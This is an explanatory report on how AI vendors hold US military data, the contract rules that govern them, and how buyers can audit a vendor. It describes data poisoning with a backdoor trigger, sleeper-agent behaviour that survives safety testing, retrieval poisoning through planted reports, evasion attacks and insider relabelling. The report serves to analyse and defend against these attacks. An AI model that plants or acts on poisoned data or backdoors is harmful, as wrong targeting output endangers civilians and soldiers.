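# Military data held by AI vendors, and how adversaries could corrupt it

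## What data AI vendors hold for the military, and how it can go wrong

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone video, search intelligence reports, plan supplies, draft paperwork and propose targets. Private vendors build much of this software and often also run it, so they hold or process military data. Some of this is training data, which consists of the examples, labels and documents a model learns from before anyone uses it. The rest is operational data, which is whatever the system receives or looks up while in use, such as sensor feeds, databases and the questions users type.

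Military data is also a large part of what the armed forces contribute to their partnership with industry. Cameron Stanley is the chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he told a congressional subcommittee that industry supplies capital and talent, while the department supplies operational data on a scale no private company could match.

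Someone who steals this data learns what a military knows and what it is looking for. Altering the data can do more harm, because software that works from false data produces wrong results, and a wrong result in a targeting system can lead to a strike on the wrong building. Most public documents on the subject are American.

### One targeting system, stage by stage

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system of the kind that worries them. Intelligence analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual troop movements. It then gives the analysts a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm from a strike for each target.

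To build such a system, a vendor would probably start with a general language model that a large AI company has trained on web pages, books and computer code. This first round of training is called pretraining, and most of its data is public. It produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and which determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

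Web text contains little about how one country's missile launchers look from a drone, so engineers train the model further on a smaller military collection, a step called fine-tuning. According to Stanley's testimony, such a collection might cover the appearance of equipment in the Indo-Pacific or local dialects in intercepts from the Middle East. Secrecy limits where this work can happen. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department wants money for secure centres that the government would own and contractors would operate.

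Images usually need labels before a vision model can learn from them. A person draws a box around each vehicle in a frame of video and types what it is, then repeats this thousands of times. Vendors often pass this work to a subcontractor. Labelling also tends to continue for as long as the system is in use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it as one of several activities that teams repeated in cycles in Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big AI programme.

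Once in use, the system needs facts newer than its training. It gets them from a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the language model searches before it answers, and from live drone, satellite, radar and intercept feeds. It also keeps the prompts (what users type) and logs of who did what. An enemy with a month of these logs would see which places the staff keeps asking about.

Custody varies from contract to contract. The usual pattern is roughly this:

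| Data | Usual holder | Who can add to it or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pretraining data | The AI company that trains the general model | Anyone who can publish on the open web |
| Military fine-tuning data | The military, or a vendor working for it | Units that supply the data, engineers who prepare it |
| Human labels | Labelling subcontractor, then vendor | Individual labellers and their supervisors |
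| Model weights | The AI company, with copies on a cloud service or military network | The company's engineers, and whoever installs updates |
| Retrieval store | A cloud service or military network, often under a vendor's management | Users with upload rights, and the writers of the documents |
| Live feeds | The military and commercial data suppliers | Sensor operators, suppliers, and the enemy in front of the sensor |
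| Prompts and logs | The cloud service or network on which the system runs | Users and administrators |

The people who can change the data are often not the ones who hold it. Even if a cloud company keeps every intruder out of a retrieval store, it can still deliver a false report that an authorised user uploaded in good faith.

### Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil

The real system most like the imaginary one is the Maven Smart System, targeting and analysis software from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes on live video, and people check the labels. A user can then select a target,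 compare the aircraft or weapons within reach and order the strike, all in the same program. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A government mapping agency produced vision models, and Palantir supplied the layer that connects the system to outside language models. One tool in that layer works on documents that users upload.

New data sources can arrive quickly. Stanley testified that his teams added new signals intelligence during the 2026 war with Iran and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. A day is little time to check where commercial data came from, and he did not describe how anyone did so.

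Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol. From 1 October, the Marine Corps made accounts available to authorised staff at every level of the commands it listed (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

Sources differ on who owns Maven. The Marine Corps message described it as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to the Defense Department. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, which therefore has limited control over the models and data pipelines. Both may be right if the Pentagon owns the data and its own installation while Palantir owns the code. For the safety of the data, ownership matters less than the fact that a company runs the software the data passes through.

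The language models inside Maven changed in 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had supplied them until a dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from military contracts, and an appeals court let the ban stand in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the same month that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Toh and Mullins doubted in October that the military had completely stopped using Claude, though the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing it date from March. A swap like this makes the same targeting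 software depend on another company's weights and all the web data used to train them.

GenAI.mil is a much larger system used for more routine work. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 as a portal to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, for its roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. All three are approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's cloud grade for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil users can chat, upload files, keep projects and build custom assistants, mostly for contracts, logistics and personnel paperwork.

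Mazol said the portal had 1.7 million users, about half a million of whom used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Within days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. Mazol's figure was probably out of date, since the Pentagon had already used it in August. Mazol also said the department would put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on its secret and top secret networks.

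OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that uploaded data stays isolated in the government environment and does not train the company's "public or commercial models". Read strictly, that wording would allow OpenAI to train a separate government model on the data. A later article, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), says more broadly that OpenAI will not use the data to train its models at all.

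In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Cody (2026) worries more about users. He argues that people grow careless with a tool they talk to every day, and that each stored project or extra login gives an intruder another way in. This is an opinion piece, and Cody concedes that no catastrophic breach has followed so far. GenAI.mil's limits may have helped. One official complained to Vincent in September that the portal could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox, but these limits also keep a compromised chatbot away from a good deal of data.

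### Theft, tampering and outage

Data has confidentiality if outsiders cannot read it, integrity if nobody has altered it without authority, and availability if the people who need it can get it in time. A spy who copies an archive of drone video breaches its confidentiality without altering it. A labeller who marks tanks as trucks compromises the data's integrity, perhaps without revealing any of it. According to Stanley's testimony, Iran attacked availability early in the 2026 war, when it targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles.

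An attacker who wants to plant false data has good reason to steal real data first. Suppose he wants the imaginary system to accept a fake report of a rocket battery in a schoolyard. To make it look real, he needs to know the format of the coordinates, the abbreviations, how much detail a drone crew normally gives, and which unit files at what hour. A stolen archive contains all of this. Stolen labels show him which mistakes the checkers let through. With stolen model weights, he can test disguises on his own computers until one works. The password he used to read the files may also let him change them.

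Theft helps an adversary corrupt the data, but it isn't necessary. Without access to a vendor's systems, anyone can publish a web page that an AI company later collects for pretraining, or park a plywood tank in a field as a decoy.

### Three ways to feed a system false data

Data poisoning means placing false or manipulated examples in the data a model learns from. For example, an enemy agent at the labelling subcontractor could label missile launchers as civilian trucks whenever they have a white stripe on the roof. The finished model would recognise ordinary launchers and pass its tests, but in wartime the enemy could paint stripes on its launchers and the model would mistake them for trucks. Engineers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and the stripe its trigger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who use the term "sleeper agents", note that in research such behaviour can survive standard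 safety measures, including tests by people who try to provoke it.

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker corrupts the documents that a system consults when it answers questions. For example, the attacker might add a report that falsely places an enemy headquarters in the basement of a clinic. When an analyst asks about the neighbourhood, the language model retrieves the report and repeats the claim, citing the report as its source. The model's weights remain as the vendor delivered them, so finding and deleting the report fixes the problem, whereas a model poisoned during training may need retraining.

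In an evasion attack, the enemy changes what the sensor records, for instance by covering a launcher with netting whose pattern makes the vision model miss it. This requires no access to the vendor's data, so even flawless security at the vendor would not prevent it.

To an analyst, the three can look alike, and all can look like ordinary error. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Newer models may well do better, but with error rates near those, a few missed launchers would not make anyone suspect sabotage.

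### How a target list is made

A target list is a vetted record of places or objects that forces may attack. In US joint doctrine, an entry begins as a nomination. An analyst opens a folder on the place and records an identifying number, exact coordinates, a physical description, what the place does and why its loss would hurt the enemy. Intelligence specialists then vet the target by checking whether the evidence in the folder points to the right building and whether the building is still used as described. Validation is a separate step, involving lawyers, to check whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement allow it. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if attacking it requires special limits or approval.

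The no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. Intelligence staff compile it from their own databases and from information sent by other agencies, allies and aid organisations. A site can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, so commanders have a procedure for removing entries. Planners check proposed strikes against the list and estimate the likely harm to civilians around the aim point.

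These checks depend heavily on records. The no-strike list doesn't protect a clinic that nobody entered on it. If the vetting officer and the AI system use the same outdated database, the officer will confirm the system's mistake. Outdated records have led to mistaken strikes before.

Speed makes false entries harder to catch. Stanley has said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war, about 340 a day, but he has not said how long anyone spent vetting each one. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Its most striking evidence is a series of exercises in which some 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq-era targeting cell of more than 2,000. That comparison measures output and is little guide to how often the smaller team would have caught a false entry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think people struggle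 to verify software's targeting recommendations independently under time pressure. They also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets.

### What the public can know

Public evidence on these risks comes from rules and audits, breach reports, theory, laboratory experiments, cases from the field, adversaries' own statements and tests of defences. Little of it directly concerns classified systems, because governments keep the programmes secret and companies treat the software as proprietary. Sometimes even the customer cannot see how a system is being used. In 2025, according to the Brennan Center, the US Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the drone maker Anduril was a "black box" in which it could not tell whether unauthorised users were reaching the data. The Army has apparently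 dealt with that problem since. Outsiders mostly have to infer the risks to secret systems from unclassified systems and civilian models.

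## Where contractors may keep military data under US rules

The Pentagon controls what vendors do with its data mostly through contract terms. The standard terms are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which contains numbered clauses that government contracting officers copy into their agreements. Clause 252.239-7010 covers cloud services, such as a chatbot that a vendor hosts for the Army. Clause 252.204-7012 covers a contractor's own networks, such as the computers of a company that labels drone video. An AI vendor may well have to follow both.

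### Cloud storage

Under DFARS's *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), a contractor must keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, which include Guam and Puerto Rico. The rule exempts data on Pentagon premises, so on a plain reading it does not apply to data on a server at an American base in Germany. A contractor may also store data elsewhere if the contracting officer gives it written permission. According to DFARS's *239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, the contracting officer only delivers that decision, and the authorizing official, a senior official who formally accepts the risk of running the system, makes it.

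Rules about where data must be stored do not limit who can log in to the servers. An engineer in another country can read or alter a file stored in Virginia without moving it, and foreign engineers have helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems.

The cloud clause requires a contractor to give authorised auditors access to its data, staff and buildings. If a court or a police force demands the data, the contractor must promptly tell the contracting officer. It must also report every cyber incident and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days afterwards. The definition of an incident includes tampering, so the contractor must report an attack even if the hacker changed records without copying any.

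This duty probably doesn't cover some ways of planting false data. An incident has to involve actions "through the use of computer networks" that affect a system or the information in it. A false web page that an AI company collects for pretraining probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody has broken into anything. It is less clear whether the duty covers a bribed labeller, who is authorized to open the files.

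### Whether a vendor may train on the data

The cloud clause forbids a contractor to access, use or disclose government data unless the contract specifically authorises it, and then only for the purposes the contract specifies. The clause does not mention training AI models, but training is a use of data in any ordinary sense, so a vendor that trained its public model on soldiers' prompts without that authorisation would break the clause. The prohibition continues after the contract ends.

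How much protection this gives depends on the rest of the contract. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have used a rewritten version of these rules, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*. The rewrite keeps the limits on storage and use, and tells the Pentagon to generally buy cloud services on commercial terms. Contracting officers must attach the vendor's terms of service to the contract. If those terms let the vendor use customer data "to improve the service", the vendor could argue that the contract specifies training as a purpose. Officers must check that commercial terms fit federal law and the agency's needs, but a busy officer could easily miss a sentence like that.

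The clause separately limits how contractors may use logs and other by-products. It defines "government-related data" as material that a contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data. The contractor may use this material only to manage the environment that supports the government's data, unless the contracting officer approves another purpose in writing.

Model weights are harder to classify. Weights that a vendor fine-tuned on military images seem to fit the definition of government-related data, because the vendor made them by processing government data. But the definition excludes software code and algorithms that are "not uniquely applied to the Government data". A vendor that wanted to reuse the weights for another customer could claim this exception.

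When a contract ends, the vendor must dispose of the data as the contract provides and confirm that it has done so. But deleting the data does not remove what a model learned from it, which remains in the model's weights. A contracting officer who wants the weights returned or destroyed should therefore write that into the contract.

### Impact Levels

Contracting officers may normally award a cloud contract only to a provider that already has a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing. The authorization must be at the level that suits the data. The Pentagon's chief information officer can waive the need for authorization, and a private cloud inside government buildings can get its authorization after the contract award, as long as this happens before operational use.

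The levels come from DISA's security guide for cloud computing. There are only four, because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them:

| Impact Level | Data allowed | Separation from other customers | Provider's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data that needs little protection | May share hardware with ordinary commercial customers | Basic background check |
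| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must by rule protect | May share hardware, with strong separation in software | US persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents) with deeper background checks |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Hardware reserved for government customers | As for level 4 |
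| 6 | Classified data up to secret | Government hardware, physically apart from unclassified systems | US citizens with a secret clearance |

This scheme does not cover top secret data. GenAI.mil's chatbots run at level 5, so a user may upload a sensitive supply plan but not a secret target list.

An Impact Level applies to data only while it is in the cloud. If a vendor exports images from a level 5 service for a subcontractor to label, the files may end up on an ordinary company network, where their protection depends on the other clause.

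### Contractors' own networks

Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors that hold controlled unclassified information on their own systems to follow Special Publication 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to a summary of the rules by the consultancy Echelon Risk + Cyber. The Pentagon still enforces the standard's second revision, which has 110 requirements. These include limiting each account to what its user needs, asking for a second proof of identity at login, keeping logs and patching known flaws.

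NIST wrote this standard to protect the confidentiality of information. Many of its measures also make tampering harder, since an intruder who can't log in can't change labels. But none of the 110 requirements makes a vendor check that a training set is correct, have a second person review a sample of the labels, or record where each image came from. A labelling company could get a perfect score while an employee was secretly labelling missile launchers as trucks.

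Both clauses pass duties down the supply chain. The cloud clause must go into every subcontract that involves or may involve cloud services, including commercial subcontracts. Clause 252.204-7012 must go to subcontractors that handle the protected information. If a defence company hires an AI firm, which hires a labelling company, which rents storage from another provider, the duties formally extend to the storage provider. But the Pentagon has a contract only with the defence company, and each firm further down has to check on the next one or take its word.

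### The certification programme and its suspension

For years, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance with SP 800-171. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to have someone else check. According to SecurityWeek, level 1 covers basic contract information, level 2 covers controlled unclassified information under SP 800-171, and level 3 adds protection against sophisticated hackers for the most critical of that information. These levels apply to a company's own security and are separate from the Impact Levels for clouds.

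A Federal Register (2025) notice phased CMMC into contracts over three years, exempting purchases solely of off-the-shelf products. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and required self-assessments. Phase II would have started a year later and required certification by an outside assessor for new level 2 contracts.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses, in a Department of War announcement. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the federal Small Business Administration had estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm about $593,800. A company of 20 people with good image-recognition software might well give up military work rather than pay that much. Officials also pointed to a shortage of approved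 assessors.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) also requires contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts, either before the next option period or at the next routine modification. Officers may still ask for self-assessments, and SP 800-171 still applies. Washington Technology concluded in *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) that the Pentagon had "essentially ended" the programme.

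The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an obvious interest in third-party checks, replied that there was "absolutely no substitute" for them. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, similarly argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Pentagon seems unsure of the alternative. In a questionnaire reproduced by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it asked industry whether self-assessments improve security in practice. Meanwhile, it is relying mainly on self-assessments, with some government-led checks.

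A task force had 60 days to review the programme. Davies said she would then allow about 15 more to compile the recommendations and promised to publish the report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). That schedule pointed to late September. By 9 September the department had more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, as SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported. That support is not very surprising, since the responses came from contractors who would have had to pay for certification. Davies wanted a more dynamic system that relied less on assessments at a single point in time.

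In late October the task force proposed several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The full report does not seem to be public. In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon for bypassing public rulemaking when it paused the outside checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

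### What Congress asked for

Congress dealt with AI more directly in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address attacks that ordinary security rules tend to miss, such as tampering with a model, hiding malicious code in a saved model file, and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems so that they resist corruption and manipulation. The Pentagon had to report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well its current practices work and where the gaps are.

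U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make that framework binding, through the DFARS or similar action, on companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. The framework must cover insider threats, theft, tampering and data poisoning in the supply chain. (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the phrase is in section 1513.) Section 1513 expressly treats training data and model weights as parts of the AI system, which removes some of the doubt that the cloud clause leaves. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

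Congress requires the secretary, before imposing any rules, to weigh their security benefits against the downsides of slowing AI development and deployment. Some such weighing is sensible, because late software can hurt soldiers too. But the comparison will probably favour lighter rules, because a vendor can estimate how long a delay would last and how much it would cost, while nobody can say how many poisoned datasets a rule would have stopped.

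Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks as far as possible, and it names CMMC as one of them. Seven months after the act passed, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments that would have done much to enforce CMMC. An AI framework built on what remains would depend largely on what vendors report about themselves.

It is hard to tell how much of this the Pentagon has delivered. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. CMMC began with a similar provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to reach contracts. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August opinion article, said the section 1512 report was still outstanding three weeks before its deadline. The report and the update go to congressional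 committees, and neither section requires the Pentagon to publish them, so outsiders could easily overlook a missed date. The cloud clause in the May 2026 edition of the DFARS still contained no duty specific to AI.

### The October 2026 Senate bill, and a British comparison

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more report regularly on their security (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to model weights and training, and any unauthorised access to or sabotage of their data or models. Every 90 days they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident,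 such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw in a model.

Under the bill, the Pentagon would learn much more about the companies behind GenAI.mil than it does under the present clauses. The bill would do less about small suppliers. A labelling firm with a $5 million contract falls far below the threshold, although its staff may be better placed to corrupt a training set than anyone at the large AI company. The bill also relies on companies to notice and report sabotage.

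Britain's Ministry of Defence grades each contract by its cyber risk. A standard contract condition, DEFCON 658, requires the supplier to meet the controls for that grade and to pass the requirement on to subcontractors. In 2025 the ministry began introducing Defence Cyber Certification, in which outside bodies assess suppliers. Not long afterwards, the Pentagon put its own independent checks on hold. The British controls, too, deal more with general cyber security than with the accuracy of training data.

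### Whether contractors comply

Rules and contracts are good evidence of what vendors have promised, but not of whether they keep those promises. The few hints about compliance are not encouraging. GovCIO's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes one account that when government assessors visit a contractor that has reported a high score, they conclude that the true score is probably 100 or 150 points lower. Scores for SP 800-171 run from 110 down to −203, so a contractor that reported a perfect 110 would actually score between 10 and −40. This is an anecdote, and the assessors may visit the companies they already worry about.

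Two industry surveys reached similar conclusions. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported that contractors had grown more confident of their compliance without a matching ability to demonstrate it. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which published the surveys, sell compliance products and services, so they benefit from such a finding. The surveys also cover defence contractors in general, and a large cloud company probably does better than a small parts supplier. Determining whether a particular AI vendor complies requires evidence about that vendor, such as its cloud authorizations, contracts and any audit results.

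## How to check where a vendor stores data and how well it protects it

A military buyer can seldom inspect a vendor's systems before signing, so it mostly has to ask questions and find ways to test the answers. The six steps below should work for most AI systems that handle military data. The example is an imaginary company called Fernhill, which sells the US Army a program that finds vehicles in drone video and answers analysts' questions about them. Fernhill rents servers in Virginia from a large cloud company, pays a labelling firm in Ohio to draw boxes around vehicles, and has a support team in Poland that keeps the software running during the US night. The data is unclassified but sensitive.

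### 1. List every kind of data, including copies

If the buyer asks Fernhill what data it holds, Fernhill will probably name the video, the labels and the trained model. Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) lists seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software (APIs and SDKs) that connect a model to other programs. He warns that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, such as training data in 2017 and model weights now.

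A military buyer needs a longer list, because people also create data by using the system. It should include documents in the retrieval store, prompts, answers, logs, error reports and backups, as well as by-products that are easy to miss. For example, a monitoring program recorded a risk score for each prompt in the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not read the scores, but they belong on the list because a thief could use them to pick out the most sensitive questions.

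The best way to find copies is to follow one item through the system. The Army's buyer picks a frame of video and traces it with a Fernhill engineer from the moment a drone unit uploads it. They find that when the software crashes, it sends an error report containing the current frame and the analyst's last question to an outside company that manages support tickets. Fernhill had left that company off its list because nobody at Fernhill thought of it as storing military data.

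### 2. Trace each item to a building, an owner and a subcontractor

For each item, the buyer needs an address or cloud region and the names of the company that owns the servers and every firm between that company and the Army. Ownership matters because companies can go bankrupt, be sold or receive court orders. It also matters to buyers outside the United States because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from an American provider even if the server is in Europe.

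Fernhill runs on an Impact Level 5 cloud, as it advertises, but the authorisation belongs to the cloud company and does not cover the software Fernhill has installed there. The labelling firm downloads its frames to an ordinary commercial account with a different provider, and the ticket company keeps its error reports in Ireland. The Army's contract probably forbids both, but nobody had checked it against where the files were stored.

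### 3. Find out who can read the data, and who can change it

Permission to read data and permission to change it are usually separate settings, but buyers tend to ask only about reading. Fernhill, a vendor, gives a buyer a list of 14 employees with access. The buyer then asks for an export from the login system that includes the country of each recent login. The export lists 31 accounts: the 14 employees, nine support staff in Poland, seven automated programs and a man who left the company in the spring.

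The support staff in Kraków need permission to restart the software, but they can also edit the database of labels, which their work doesn't require. One of them could relabel a missile launcher as a truck. The labelling firm in Ohio has its own accounts, so the buyer needs a similar export from that firm. It also helps to ask who can create accounts, since an administrator who can't open any files may be able to create a user who can open them all.

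### 4. Find out who holds the encryption keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Fernhill truthfully says that it encrypts everything, but a buyer learns little from that without knowing who can use the keys. Fernhill keeps its keys in the cloud company's key service. Its administrators and two of the support staff can use them at any time, and the Army has no way to withdraw them.

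If the Army held the keys itself, it could cut Fernhill off in a minute by disabling them, which would also make the backups unreadable. That would not help with the frames in Ohio, because the labelling firm needs readable pictures and has already decrypted its copies. The Army would also risk losing its own data if it lost the keys.

### 5. Check retention, deletion and reuse

Fernhill promises in its contract to delete data within 30 days after the work ends, but it keeps backups for a year. Its managers had never closely read the labelling firm's standard terms, which let that firm keep sample images to train new staff and improve its automatic labelling tool. Army images would therefore help to build a product for the labelling firm's other clients.

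The buyer should get a retention period for every item on the list from step 1 and a deletion date for the fine-tuned weights. It should also ask separately whether the vendor may use the data to train its general models, a model for other government customers, or a tool that it considers part of "the service". A vendor can honestly say it doesn't train its general models on the data while using the data for the other two purposes.

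### 6. Test the answers

To test deletion, the buyer sends made-up, harmless frames with hidden marks through the system and then asks Fernhill to delete them. After the deadline, Fernhill restores a backup at the buyer's request, and the marked frames come back. The buyer also asks the support team to open a file and checks whether the access appears in the log that the Army can see. Finally, the buyer disables the main encryption key in a test copy of the system. Any data that is still readable has a second key or an unencrypted copy that nobody listed.

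The last test checks the data's integrity. With Fernhill's agreement, someone with an ordinary labelling account changes 50 labels in a practice dataset. Nobody notices, and the next training run uses the altered labels. The earlier steps could not have found this problem, because the person was authorized to open and edit the file. A buyer with only a day should probably spend it on the account export and this test, since vendors rarely volunteer either and neither needs expensive equipment.

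### What each kind of proof is worth

Few buyers can test everything, so they also rely on documents from the vendor. From weakest to strongest, these are roughly:

| Proof | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's word | What the vendor is willing to promise | Whether the promise is true |
| Self-assessment | Someone at the vendor went through a list of controls | Honest mistakes and generous scoring |
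| SOC 2 report | An outside accounting firm examined the controls within an agreed scope | Systems and subcontractors outside that scope |
| Government cloud authorisation | A cloud service met the government's security requirements | Software that customers install on it, and data that leaves it |
| Third-party assessment of the vendor | The vendor's own network met a fixed standard when assessors visited | Later changes, and anything the standard leaves out |
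| Inspection | What the buyer's own people saw and whom they questioned | Whatever the vendor tidied away, and remote access from elsewhere |
| Technical test | What actually happened when someone tried it | Everything the testers did not try |

The order isn't strict. The government's examiners may well be tougher than a private assessor, but a cloud authorisation ranks lower here because it often belongs to the host rather than the vendor. A promise is also more valuable when the buyer writes it into a contract with a penalty for breaking it.

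Cloud and software companies commonly offer customers SOC 2 reports, which need careful reading. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Security is the only compulsory subject. The vendor may add others, including "processing integrity", which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even a report on processing integrity would not reveal a false label, because a system can process a false label completely and accurately. Vendors may also leave subcontractors out of the examination, so Fernhill could have a clean report that doesn't cover Ohio.

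Anthropic's history shows the limits of some approvals. The company received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude got cloud authorisations up to Impact Level 5. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Whether or not that was justified, the Pentagon was now asking if it could trust Anthropic's next model, which the clearance and authorisations were never meant to establish.

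The same gap exists for training data. In AFCEA's *AI as an Insider Threat*, Shaun Rieth, a former Air Force cyber operator, proposes that AI vendors add a section to their SOC 2 reports on how they verify data sources and protect training data. He argues that customers should ask about this section if it is missing, and treat the tool as unusable if they can't validate the sources. This rule is reasonable for Fernhill's drone images, which came from known units. But if applied strictly, it would rule out nearly all general language models, because nobody can vouch for the billions of web pages they learned from.

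### What the main protections do

Most of the documents above concern a handful of technical protections. Sherman sorts data into three states (at rest, in motion and in processing) and finds that existing good practice already covers many of the risks. But he thinks encryption and access controls are the wrong tools against poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. His argument is conceptual and he did not test it on a real vendor, but Fernhill's 50 false labels are an example of what he means.

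Encryption at rest protects files if someone steals the disk, but not from a support worker who logs in, because the software decrypts files for any account with permission. Encryption in transit protects data only while it moves between computers. During computation, the processor normally needs readable data. Some newer chips keep that data in a sealed area of memory that even the cloud company's administrators can't read. The chip also signs a statement of which program is running, so a customer can check the program before releasing the decryption key. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted secrets from them. These chips also don't prevent a program from training on poisoned data.

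Cloud companies keep customers apart with software or, for more sensitive work, separate hardware. The weak points tend to be the things customers still share, such as the login system, administrator tools and the update process. An intruder who controls one of these may reach many customers at once.

Some military networks have no connection to the internet. This makes theft much harder, because a thief has to get the data out. It helps less against false data, because staff still bring in software updates, new images and intelligence reports on drives or through guarded gateways, and someone who hides a false report among them doesn't need to get anything out.

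Cleared staff have passed a government background check, including foreign ties, debts and criminal record. This makes it less likely that Fernhill has hired a spy, but the check doesn't test whether a labeller can tell a launcher from a fuel truck.

Tamper-evident logs use a little mathematics. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different code. For each new log entry *e*ₙ, the system computes

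*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

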